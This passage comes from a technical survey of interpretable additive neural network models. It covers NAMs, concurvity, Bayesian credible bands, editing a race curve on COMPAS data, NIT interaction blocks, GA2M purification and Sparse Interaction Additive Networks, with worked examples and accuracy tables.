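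Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks struggle to learn such jumps. In a toy experiment, they took 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels for each input with that probability. They wanted the network to overfit, that is, to reproduce the jagged pattern of these 10,000 examples. A network with 1,024 ReLU units learned a fairly smooth curve even after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did a network with three hidden layers. The difficulty lay in the training, since both networks had enough units to represent the pattern and the problem disappeared when each gradient step used all the data instead of a small batch.

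Their remedy was the exp-centred (ExU) unit, which computes

h(x) = f(eʷ · (x − b)),

where w and b are learned and f is an activation function. The slope is eʷ, so adding 1 to w multiplies the slope by about 2.7. An ordinary unit would need a very large weight to become as steep. Agarwal and colleagues start w at around 3 to 4, which corresponds to slopes of about 20 to 55, because the units failed to learn jagged curves from standard starting values.

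The activation f is a ReLU with an upper limit, such as 1. With w = 4, the unit's output rises from 0 to 1 over an input interval of width 0.018 and is flat elsewhere. The inputs in the toy experiment are 0.02 apart, so one unit can create a jump between two neighbouring inputs. A plain ReLU changes the curve everywhere beyond its kink, so correcting one point disturbs all the points after it. The ExU network fitted the toy data far better than the ReLU networks.

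On real data the advantage was small. ExU and ReLU sub-networks reached about the same accuracy on MIMIC-II, and tuning selected ReLU for three of five datasets. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2024), Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues tested NAMs on the newer MIMIC-III data, where the ExU version reached an AUC of 77.6% and a ReLU version 78.9%. On artificial data the ExU curves followed the noise, even for a feature with no effect. The dnamite package of Van Ness and Udell handles jumps without ExU units by dividing each feature's range into bins, learning a set of numbers for each bin, and averaging them over neighbouring bins. The user sets how far the averaging extends, which controls how smooth the curve is.

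### Sharing basis functions between features

A separate network for each feature becomes expensive when there are thousands of features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, replace the sub-networks with a single network that takes one number and returns B numbers h₁(x), …, h_B(x), usually with B = 100. The model applies this network to each feature in turn, and each feature combines the results with its own coefficients:

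fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ_B h_B(xᵢ).

The model remains additive because the shared network takes only one feature at a time as input. In the block-diagonal picture, all the blocks are identical, and only the last layer differs between features.

Each extra feature adds 101 parameters to the neural basis model, on top of 62,820 for the shared network, compared with 6,402 per feature in a NAM. The two models are about the same size at 10 features. At 1,000 features, the NAM has 6.4 million parameters and the neural basis model has 164,000. On a text dataset with 146,016 features, one for each word in the vocabulary, the NAM has 984 million and the neural basis model has 18 million. The neural basis model is also slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.564 on the California data compared with 0.572 for the NAM.

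The basis model's curves are also more repeatable. Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on the California data from different random starting weights. The average standard deviation of the curves was 0.99 for the NAM and 0.20 for the basis model, and the NAM's curves diverged mostly where data were sparse. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation further with a layer that learns which features to keep.

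### What additivity costs in accuracy

The next table gives the results Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2021. The first two columns show the root-mean-square error for house prices (in units of $100,000) and credit scores, so lower is better. The last two show how well a model ranks deaths in intensive care and fraudulent card payments above other cases, so higher is better.

| Model | California Housing | FICO credit scores | MIMIC-II deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) |
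|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 4.344 | 0.791 | 0.975 |
| NAM | 0.562 | 3.490 | 0.830 | 0.980 |
| Additive model of boosted trees | 0.557 | 3.512 | 0.835 | 0.976 |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | 0.532 | 3.345 | 0.844 | 0.981 |
| Dense network | 0.492 | 3.324 | 0.832 | 0.978 |

The NAM matched the additive model of boosted trees, which was then the most accurate additive method. On MIMIC-II it was 0.002 behind the dense network, less than the variation between test folds. On house prices the gap was 0.070, or about $7,000, as one would expect because latitude and longitude interact.

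The accuracy gap between NAMs and unrestricted models varies more on other datasets. When Radenovic and colleagues predicted forest type from map data, a NAM was right 73.6% of the time and a dense network 96.9%. But on a binary version of the credit data, the NAM did slightly better than the dense network. The same researchers also reached an error of 0.443 on California Housing with unrestricted boosted trees, so the 2021 table understates how much additivity increases error there. A later section covers models that add back interactions between pairs of features.

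In the worst case, an additive model does no better than a constant prediction that ignores the features. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. XOR has a four-corner difference of −2, while every additive prediction has one of 0, so the errors at the four corners, added and subtracted in the same way, must come to −2. The squared error is smallest when the corners share this total equally, with an error of size ½ at each, which makes every prediction ½. A model that adds log-odds also predicts ½ everywhere, because half of the outcomes are 1 whichever value either feature takes.

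Both curves are flat here, although the two features together completely determine the outcome. A feature with a flat curve can therefore still matter a great deal in combination with another. The shape of the curves also depends on how often each combination of values occurs. If x₁ and x₂ are never both 1, the additive function x₁ + x₂ fits perfectly.

### Concurvity: different curves, same predictions

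The main objection to reading a NAM's curves is that when features are correlated, different sets of curves can fit the data equally well. If every combination of feature values occurs in the data, the predictions determine each curve up to a constant, because varying one feature with the others fixed traces out its curve. Correlated features leave some combinations out. For example, suppose x₂ always equals |x₁| and the outcome is x₂. A model can fit perfectly with a straight line in x₂, a V-shaped curve in x₁, or any mixture of the two.

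Statisticians call this concurvity. Formally, there are functions g₁, …, gₚ, not all zero, and a constant c₀ such that

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

for every case in the data. Adding any multiple of these functions to the model's curves leaves its predictions on the data unchanged. In the example, x₁ and x₂ have no linear correlation if x₁ follows a bell curve around zero, so a table of ordinary correlations would give no warning.

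Even approximate concurvity can make a NAM's curves misleading. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated outcomes from 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin x₆ plus noise, where x₅ was x₃² plus a little noise. A NAM that used x₁, x₅ and x₆ had a test error of 0.528, and one that used x₃ in place of x₅ had a test error of 0.539, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. The second model had a clear curve for x₃, even though x₃ does not appear in the formula. Zhang and colleagues therefore urge caution in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

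Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, add a penalty for concurvity to the training loss. The penalty is the absolute correlation between two sub-networks' outputs, averaged over all pairs. If every such correlation is zero, exact concurvity among the permitted curves is impossible. They trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on the California data. The contributions of population and the number of households were small with the penalty, whereas without it they were large and mostly cancelled each other out. The penalty lowered the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the test error from about 0.58 to 0.64, an increase nearly as large as the gap between the NAM and the dense network in the 2021 table.

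The penalty makes the curves easier to read partly by making the model rely on some correlated features over others, and which ones it relies on can be arbitrary. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, it used one or the other depending on its random starting weights. On the California data, the importance of latitude and longitude clustered around two values across the 60 runs. Zhang and colleagues note that sub-networks with uncorrelated outputs can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. Di Cecco suggests combining the penalty with one on interactions, but has not tested the combination.

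Zhang and colleagues prefer to show experts several models that predict about equally well, so that the experts can choose among them using their knowledge of the subject. This seems more honest when the data don't clearly favor one model, though a single set of curves would be more convenient.

### Bayesian NAMs and credible bands

Another response is to draw each curve with a band that shows its uncertainty, as Bouchiat and colleagues do with a Bayesian NAM. They use a prior distribution that favours small weights, with a separate strength for each sub-network, and train the model to find the most probable weights. Near these weights, they approximate each sub-network by a linear function of its weights. This gives a normal distribution over the weights, from which they calculate a variance at every point of the curve. The plotted band extends two standard deviations to either side of the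 curve.

Training also adjusts the strength of each prior to make the observed data as probable as possible, averaged over the plausible weights. A strong prior shrinks a sub-network's output to zero, so unneeded features are removed from the model. On MIMIC-III, the Bayesian NAM reached an AUC of 79.6%, two points above the ExU version but only 0.7 points above the ReLU version, so much of the gain over the ExU version came from avoiding ExU units.

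These bands leave out most of the uncertainty that concurvity creates. Bouchiat and colleagues compute each band as if the other curves were fixed, so that vertical shifts between curves don't widen it. They illustrate this with two unknown numbers that should sum to 20, with an error of about 1, and a weak preference for small values. If both numbers can vary, each has a standard deviation of about 7, because one can rise while the other falls. If one is fixed, the other's standard deviation is about 1. A curve with a narrow band could therefore still look quite different if a correlated feature's curve changed too.

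Their medical data contain such a case. Low blood bicarbonate is a sign of a dangerous excess of acid. The Bayesian NAM learned a flat curve for bicarbonate because another measurement, the anion gap, carried the same information. When the researchers removed the anion gap and retrained the model, the curve showed higher risk at low bicarbonate. A doctor who saw only the first model might have concluded that bicarbonate was irrelevant.

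Bouchiat and colleagues found that the ReLU sub-networks in an ensemble tend to learn almost the same curve, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) adds the variation between ensemble members to a Bayesian estimate of each member's uncertainty, and tests the resulting intervals in simulations. The R package *neuralGAM* (2025) switches off random hidden units during prediction and measures how much the curves vary.

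*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian approach to choosing which terms, including interactions, the model contains. It requires every term to average zero over each of its features, which gives any function a unique decomposition. But if correlated features leave parts of the input space empty, the data do not determine the function there, so the ambiguity remains.

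### Does zeroing the race curve remove the bias?

Agarwal and colleagues suggest correcting bias by editing a NAM's curves. Their example involves COMPAS, a commercial score that informs decisions on bail, sentencing and parole in the United States. They trained a NAM to predict reoffending, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016. Its race curve gave Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. They propose setting this curve to zero after training, which would lower the AUC but might make the model fairer. They advise against leaving race out from the start, because the bias would then probably spread to correlated features.

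Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that supports this advice. Suppose the expected outcome is a constant plus f(X) + h(Z), where Z is race and X stands for the other features. The best model without Z does not learn f(X) but

f(X) + E[h(Z) | X],

where the second term is the part of the race effect that the other features can predict. Training with race and then setting h to zero avoids this extra term, at least if the model has separated the two effects correctly.

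The predictions can still differ between groups after the race curve is set to zero. In a made-up example, suppose the race curve adds 0.5 to the log-odds of one group relative to another, and each previous arrest adds 0.3. If the first group averages four previous arrests and the second two, the average gap is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. Without the race curve, it is 0.6. The curves don't show whether this remaining gap is also bias, which depends on whether the arrest records reflect people's behaviour or how the police treated them.

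Correlation between features also makes their effects hard to separate. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that the error in an estimated effect can be up to 1/√(1 − ρ²) times the error in the predictions, where ρ is the highest correlation between any transformations of X and Z. This factor is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The training penalties may add to the problem. Feature dropout encourages a NAM to spread an effect across correlated features, and the recidivism model was the only one of five for which tuning selected a nonzero dropout rate. The output penalty also favors spreading, because two equal contributions have a smaller sum of squares than one contribution of the same total size. Part of the race effect may therefore sit in other curves, and zeroing the race curve would not remove that part. A concurvity penalty would not solve this because, according to Pfeuffer and colleagues,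 a model trained with one no longer estimates the direct effects.

A single race curve can also hide an interaction. Agarwal and colleagues trained another NAM with separate outputs for men and women, which lets the effect of every other feature depend on sex. The men's race curve resembled the original, as expected, since 81% of the defendants were men. Compared with the men's curve, the women's was lower for Black defendants and higher for white and Hispanic defendants. Setting the shared curve to zero would therefore subtract a mostly male pattern from the predictions for women.

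## Disjoint blocks that learn which features to combine

A NAM gives each sub-network only one feature, so it can't represent any interaction. A designer could give some sub-networks two or three features each, but would have to know in advance which features to combine. *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (Tsang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that learns these groups during training. The model, also called NIT, adds up the outputs of separate blocks, and each block learns which few features to use. The blocks share no hidden units, but two blocks may use the same feature.

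### Entangled interactions

An experiment on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, a function with two separate interactions, motivated NIT. Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 examples, with each feature uniform between −1 and 1, and used a third of them for training. They trained dense networks with four hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. Some networks had no weight penalty, some had an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and some an L2 penalty on their squares.

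They say a hidden unit entangles two interactions if nonzero weights connect it to all the features of both and also to the output. To count such units, they set all weights below a threshold to zero and followed the remaining connections, then repeated this for a wide range of thresholds. With either penalty, most first-layer units that carried a product carried only one. In the second layer, nearly all units that carried a product carried both, at every threshold.

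Entangling prevents a reader from assigning a second-layer unit to one product, but it does not make the predictions wrong, because later weights can cancel the unwanted mixtures. The count also covers units one at a time, which can make a layer look more mixed than it is. Let p = x₁x₂ and q = x₃x₄, and suppose two second-layer units compute ReLU(p + q + 2) and ReLU(p − q + 2). Since p and q stay between −1 and 1, the inputs to the ReLUs are never negative, and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Each unit mixes the products, but the units' sum is 2p + 4 and their difference is 2q, so the layer as a whole keeps the products separate. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests for this in trained networks by checking whether an orthogonal or other invertible transformation of the layer reveals modules that are not visible in the original units.

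### Gates and a cap on the order

In NIT, each first-layer unit belongs to one of B blocks but can take input from every feature. From the second layer on, units take input only from their own block, so the upper weight matrices are block-diagonal, as in a NAM. The first layer stays dense because penalized networks already tend to separate interactions in that layer. This tendency is also why Tsang and colleagues could infer interactions from first-layer weights.

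Each block has one gate for every feature. A gate of 0 disconnects the feature from all units in the block, and a gate of 1 lets it in. The number of open gates, k̂ᵢ for block i, is therefore an upper limit on the order of any interaction in that block. A strict choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so NIT uses a method from Louizos, Welling and Kingma. During training, each gate is a random number that is usually close to 0 or 1 and can be exactly 0. Gradient descent adjusts the probability that each gate is open.

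Training minimizes the prediction error plus the regularizer

L_K = max(maxᵢ k̂ᵢ − K, 0) + λ(k̂₁ + … + k̂_B)/B̃,

where K is the highest order allowed, B̃ is the number of blocks with at least one open gate, and λ is the strength of the second term. The first term penalizes the largest block if it exceeds K, and the second rewards a low average order. The following gate matrix has four blocks and four features.

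| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Order k̂ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Block 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Block 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With K = 2 and λ = 0.1, block 1 exceeds the cap by one feature, so the first term is 1. The three non-empty blocks have an average order of 2, so the second term is 0.2 and the total is 1.2. Closing the gate for x₁ in block 1 reduces the first term to 0 and the average order to 5/3, so the total falls to 0.17.

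If the outcome has a variance of 1, ignoring the features and predicting the mean for every case gives an average squared error of 1. The penalty for exceeding the cap by one feature in a single block is just as large.

The second term is partly meant to empty unneeded blocks, but it averages only over non-empty ones, so emptying a block can raise the average. Once the gate for x₁ has closed, for example, the orders are 2, 2 and 1, and emptying block 3 would raise the average from 1.67 to 2. The gradient does not reflect this jump, because B̃ changes only when a block's last gate closes. Until then, the gradient pushes every open gate towards zero with the same strength, so in practice the term can still empty blocks.

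### Two training phases, and a variant without preset blocks

NIT trains in two phases. The first phase trains the weights and gates together under the regularizer until the largest order is at most K and has stopped changing. The second phase fixes the gates, drops the regularizer, and continues training the weights. Tsang and colleagues randomly reinitialized the weights between the phases in case the first had gotten stuck in a poor solution.

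A variant removes the blocks and gives each weight its own gate. To estimate the order of each unit in the last hidden layer, it multiplies the gate matrices of all layers. Apart from a normalization, each entry of the product counts the open paths from one feature to one unit. The function s/(c + |s|), with c = 0.01, turns a count s of 1 into 0.990 and a count of 3 into 0.997, while 0 remains 0. Adding these values over the features gives approximately the number of features with an open path to the unit. Capping the order of the units in the last hidden layer is enough, since the final sum creates no new interactions.

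With K set to 0, so that the first term penalized every feature in the largest unit, this variant reached an error of 0.43 on California Housing with a maximum order of 3. On the Bike Sharing data, which record hourly bicycle rentals, it reached 0.26 with a maximum order of 6. The block version reached 0.240 on the same data with order 4, so the variant produced larger interactions without improving accuracy. However, the variant used smaller networks and needed no restart between phases.

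### Accuracy in 2018 and in a later rerun

The next table gives the main results from 2018. The first two columns show the root-mean-square error in standard deviations of the outcome, so the California figures are not directly comparable with those for the NAM. The last column shows how well each model ranked intensive-care patients by their risk of readmission within 30 days. The next section covers GA2M, an additive model with selected functions of two features.

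| Model | California Housing | Bike Sharing | MIMIC-III (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Additive model | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GA2M | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| NIT, K = 2 | 0.448 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| NIT, K = 3 | 0.437 | 0.26 | – |
| NIT, K = 4 | 0.43 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| NIT, K = 6 | – | – | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.435 | 0.243 | 0.685 |
| Dense network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.771 |

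Larger groups helped most clearly on Bike Sharing. Pairs alone closed almost three quarters of the gap between the additive model and the dense network, and groups of up to four features closed 94% of it. On California Housing, pairs alone matched the dense network to within the variation between test folds. On MIMIC-III, even the additive model came within 0.021 of the dense network, and the spread between folds was more than 0.01, so there is little evidence here that interactions matter for readmission.

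Tsang and colleagues also trained NIT to tell cats from deer in photographs, using 3,072 pixel values as features. With K = 20 it matched the dense network's AUC of 0.860, although its 20 blocks could use at most 400 of the pixel values. GA2M, which had 4.7 million possible pairs to search, ran for several days on this task without converging.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, reran NIT on four datasets with K = 3 and 20 blocks. It was less accurate than a dense network on all four and more accurate than GA2M on three. On the fourth, bank marketing, its AUC was 0.894 with a spread of 0.037, about 14 times the dense network's, probably because some runs settled on poor feature groups.

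The same researchers criticize NIT for giving only some features a curve of their own. Their variant, PiLiB, adds a piecewise linear curve for every feature outside the blocks and replaces each k̂ᵢ in the second term with k̂ᵢ − 2 to steer the blocks towards pairs. PiLiB was more accurate than NIT on three of the four datasets but less accurate on bicycle rentals. The extra curves are a more likely reason for the improvement than the new penalty, because subtracting a constant does not change the gradient.

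### What the learned groups mean

At K = 2, a reader can plot an entire NIT model. On one split of the MIMIC-III data, the model consisted of six curves and four heat maps, using 12 of the 40 features in total. One heat map showed a lower risk of readmission for patients with a higher SOFA score, a measure of how severely a patient's organs are failing. The risk also fell sharply when a patient's minimum temperature approached 40°C. Tsang and colleagues found both patterns in the raw readmission rates too. The sickest patients may die before they can be readmitted, so a low predicted risk doesn't necessarily mean a patient is doing well.

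Blood urea appeared in this model both as a curve and in a heat map with albumin, so its curve alone does not show its whole contribution. Several blocks can also learn to use the same features, or one block can use a subset of another's. An analyst can merge these blocks after training, but NIT does nothing to prevent the overlap.

The blocks also may not contain the true interactions. NIT separated the two products in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ at every threshold and predicted about as well as the dense network. In one of the three public reviews of *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018), the reviewer called this test too simple and asked for tests on several polynomials of different orders. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find the correct groups, because gradient descent can stop at a local optimum. For example, a full block containing x₁ and x₃ has to exceed the cap or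 lose one of them before it can add x₂.

The same reviewer objected that connected features don't necessarily interact, since a ReLU unit whose inputs all stay above its kink only adds its features. The regularizer therefore limits an upper bound on the interaction order. This still guarantees that the true order doesn't exceed the bound, but the orders that NIT reports may be too high, and the penalty also discourages groups whose features don't interact.

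After the authors' reply, another reviewer was still concerned that the dense networks in the comparison were smaller than the NIT models. A larger dense network might have widened the gap on Bike Sharing. The reviewer also expected the search for K to become slow on richer data. NIT trains only one model for a given K, whereas GA2M has to examine every pair of features. But an analyst who does not know the right K must train NIT again for each candidate. The first training phase also takes longer with more features or blocks.

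### Groups without shared features

Chen and Ye (2022), in *Generalized Groves of Neural Additive Models*, use a stricter division, in which no feature belongs to two groups. They designed their models for finance, where regulation requires transparency. Each model fits a straight line to each of some features, a separate curve to each of others, and divides the rest into groups, each with its own network. Two features share a group if they interact directly or are linked by a chain of interacting features.

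This rule can merge many features that hardly interact. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, the features interact only in pairs, but the rule puts all four in one group because x₂ and x₃ link them. NIT could represent the same function with three blocks of two features. In its MIMIC-III model, albumin appeared in one heat map with urea and in another with magnesium. The groves rule would combine all three into a single block, which one heat map can't show. With 20 features, it can be enough for 19 of the 190 possible pairs to interact for the rule to merge everything into one block, a dense network that can form interactions of order 20.

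In return, each feature's whole effect is in one group, whereas NIT divided urea's effect between a curve and a heat map. Some formal proofs about predictions also depend on such merged groups, as a later section shows.

Grouping the features requires deciding which ones interact. A common test is to fit one model with the features together and another with them in separate terms, then keep them separate if accuracy barely falls. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, show how this test can go wrong when the data lack some combinations of feature values. In their example, a borrower's probability of default depends on two counts of late payments.

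| Payments over 60 days late | None 30–59 days late | One 30–59 days late | Two 30–59 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.35 | – |
| Two | 0.4 | – | – |

The four-corner difference is 0.35 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.15, so the counts interact. But if no borrower in the data has one late payment of each kind, an additive model fits the data perfectly and predicts 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for such a borrower, which is higher than the 0.4 for two payments over 60 days late. A borrower with one of each could improve their score by leaving the more recent debt unpaid for another month.

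Chen and Ye therefore require that an extra payment over 60 days late always raises the risk at least as much as an extra one of 30–59 days. In an additive model with smooth rising curves, the curve for the longer delays must then be at least as steep at every point as the other curve is at its steepest. If it levels off completely at any point, the other curve must be flat throughout. They avoid this restriction by putting the two features in one sub-network, even if the data suggest separating them, and they penalize violations of the requirement during training. Using knowledge about lending to choose the group seems wise when the missing combinations are ones that borrowers may deliberately avoid.

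### Learned structure in recent networks

More recent work has reduced the computation needed to select features, mostly by fixing the size of the groups in advance. Kishimoto and colleagues use sub-networks with one or two inputs, and training selects the feature for each input. At first, an input receives a weighted mixture of all the features. Over the first 4,000 training steps, the weights concentrate on one feature, so the finished model can't contain interactions among more than two features.

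With 500 features, a model with a separate network for every feature and every pair has 850 million parameters. The researchers' model, which selects pairs, has 7.5 million, with 500 networks for single features and 500 for pairs. On small greyscale images of clothing, its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 86.3% for a NAM and 91.0% for a dense network. On two other datasets, logistic regression was more accurate than any of the additive models. The researchers report that the method's advantages fade below 100 features, and they did not test whether the method selects the true pairs.

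*Differentiable Sparsity via $D$-Gating* (2025) addresses the simpler problem of switching off whole shape functions in a NAM. It multiplies each sub-network's weights by extra gate factors and applies a squared penalty to both the weights and the gates. With one gate factor, the smallest penalty for a given product is proportional to the product's size rather than its square, so the penalty can push unneeded sub-networks all the way to zero. In a simulation with 5 informative features, 15 irrelevant ones and 1,000 examples, versions with more gate factors had clearly lower prediction error than a NAM trained directly with a penalty on whole sub-networks.

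Other researchers try to form blocks among the hidden units without restricting which features each block can use. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measure the share of a layer's squared weights that lie within clusters of units. In an ordinary image classifier split into two clusters, this share was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. They then changed the training loss to reward a higher share. A small transformer trained this way on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, still solved the task with its clusters completely separated.

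The separate clusters did not specialize more than those in ordinary networks. In the image classifier, some clusters were responsible for particular classes, such as trucks, but this also happened without the reward. The reward did shrink the circuits, the parts of the network that a given prediction needs. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a related idea to networks that learn by trial and error. It penalizes longer connections more heavily, which encourages units to form local modules, and then finds the modules with a clustering algorithm. Neither training method limits the interaction order, because a module in either kind of network can still take every feature as input.

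## Adding back selected pairs and larger groups of features

A designer can also start from an additive model and add terms for a few chosen pairs or larger groups of features. Choosing the groups is the hard part, because the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of features, d. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs and 2ᵈ subsets in total.

| Data | Features | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
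| California Housing | 8 | 28 | 56 | 256 |
| Bike Sharing | 13 | 78 | 286 | 8,192 |
| MIMIC-III | 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1.07 billion |
| Song Year | 90 | 4,005 | 117,480 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

### GA2M and the Explainable Boosting Machine

In 2013, Lou, Caruana and colleagues extended the additive model with functions of two features and called the result GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The second sum covers only selected pairs. A reader can plot each pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution.

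Lou and colleagues fit the model in two stages. The first stage builds the curves from boosted decision trees, small trees that each correct part of the error left by earlier ones. Each tree may use only one feature, so the trees for each feature add up to a step-shaped curve. The procedure cycles through the features many times, making a small correction to one curve at a time.

The second stage freezes the curves and works on the residual, the part of the outcome they don't predict. A quick test called FAST scores every pair of features. It cuts each feature's range in two, which divides the data into four boxes, and predicts the average residual in each box. The pair's score is the largest reduction in squared error that any choice of cuts achieves. The curves already explain most of what single features can, so large differences between the boxes usually indicate an interaction, much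 as a four-corner difference does. Each of the highest-scoring pairs then gets a term built from trees that may use both features.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), part of Microsoft's open-source InterpretML package, is a widely used implementation. It averages models trained on different samples of the data. Because trees produce step functions, its curves can follow sharp jumps without special components such as the ExU units in the first NAMs.

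### Purifying the pair terms

Adding a pair term creates a new ambiguity, even when every combination of feature values occurs in the data. Any function of x₁ can move from the curve f₁ into the pair term f₁₂ without changing any prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with logical operations. Because x₁ AND x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ OR x₂), two models can make identical predictions even if one has an AND table as its pair term and the other has an OR table.

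They define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can explain. Every row and column in a pair's table must therefore average zero. Their algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the curve of the feature that labels the rows, then does the same for the columns. Finally, it moves each curve's average into the model's constant term.

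For example, suppose a model has two features that are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The curve for each feature is flat, and the pair table adds 4 when both features are 1.

| Step | Table at 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 | Curve of x₁ at 0 and 1 | Curve of x₂ at 0 and 1 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Move row averages | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
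| Move column averages | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| Centre the curves | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 |

Every line of the table gives a prediction of 4 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. At the start, neither feature appears to have an effect of its own. At the end, each raises the output by 2 on average, and the pair table contains only the alternating pattern of XOR. The pair table's four-corner difference is still 4, because a number subtracted from a whole row or column cancels out of it. Starting from an OR table would give the same alternating pattern with the signs reversed.

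The result also depends on how common each combination is. If x₂ equaled 1 in 90% of cases, independently of x₁, then raising x₁ would add 3.6 on average instead of 2, even though the model would be the same. With unequal weights, correcting the columns can unbalance the rows again, so the algorithm repeats both steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the remaining imbalance at least halves each time. They also point out that the correct weights are those of the true population, which an analyst can only estimate.

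The model for the California data consisted of boosted trees of depth 2, in which each case passes through at most two splits per tree. The raw heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, where the data contain no houses. After purification, this artifact disappeared and the map showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

Purification also changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment, which had tested random forests on genetic data simulated from several formulas. The results had suggested that the forests were poor at learning interactions. The "interaction only" formula was the product of two variants, but after purification it has main effects of 0.5. A "synergistic" formula has main effects of 1.5 and an interaction of the same strength as the first formula's. The forests had found equally strong interactions more easily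 when the main effects were larger.

Van Ness and Udell describe two remedies for the ambiguity. A modeller can fit and freeze the curves before adding pairs, as GA2M and their own dnamite package do, or fit everything together and purify afterwards. Freezing the curves isn't always enough. In a GA2M trained on MIMIC-III, purification barely changed the curve for age but clearly changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many pair terms. Purifying the finished model therefore seems worthwhile with either method.

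### Sparse Interaction Additive Networks

GA2M models interactions only between pairs of features. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, use a dense network to choose groups of up to five features. They first train this network on the data, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units, so that it can form any interaction. They then measure how strongly its output depends jointly on a group of features by adapting Archipelago, a method that requires only the network's outputs (see the section on scoring interactions).

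The search starts with single features and keeps those whose average score on held-out data exceeds a threshold. It considers a larger group only if a given share of the smaller groups inside it (one half in all the experiments) has passed, and it stops at a maximum group size K. Enouen and Liu then train a new model, the Sparse Interaction Additive Network (SIAN), on the original data. SIAN has one small sub-network for each selected group, with layers of 16, 12 and 8 units, and adds up the sub-networks' outputs.

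Statisticians call the rule behind this search heredity. As the first section explained, a triple can interact only if all three of its pairs do. If ten pairs among 30 features interact, at most ten of the 4,060 triples can. Requiring only half of the smaller groups within a candidate to interact leaves more candidates to test, but a real triple is then not excluded because the interaction in one of its pairs was underestimated.

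An older form of heredity allows a pair only if the model already has main effects for both features (strong heredity) or at least one of them (weak heredity). GAMI-Net, a neural pairwise model from 2020, uses the weak form. Restricting pairs this way saves time but can fail on XOR, where both main effects are flat, so a selection step may drop them and thereby exclude the pair. Enouen and Liu's definition avoids this problem because a feature counts as active if the output ever changes with it, even if its average effect is zero.

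They tested the method on seven datasets. In Song Year, the task is to predict a song's release year from measurements of its sound, and in Higgs Boson, it is to identify which simulated particle collisions produced a Higgs boson. The first five rows of the table give mean squared errors, where lower is better, and the last two give AUCs, where higher is better.

| Data | Rows | Features | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | EBM with pairs | Dense network |
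|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances Energy | 19,735 | 30 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 1.053 | 0.945 |
| Bike Sharing | 17,379 | 13 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.124 | 0.374 |
| California Housing | 20,640 | 8 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| Wine Quality | 6,497 | 12 | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.498 | 0.495 |
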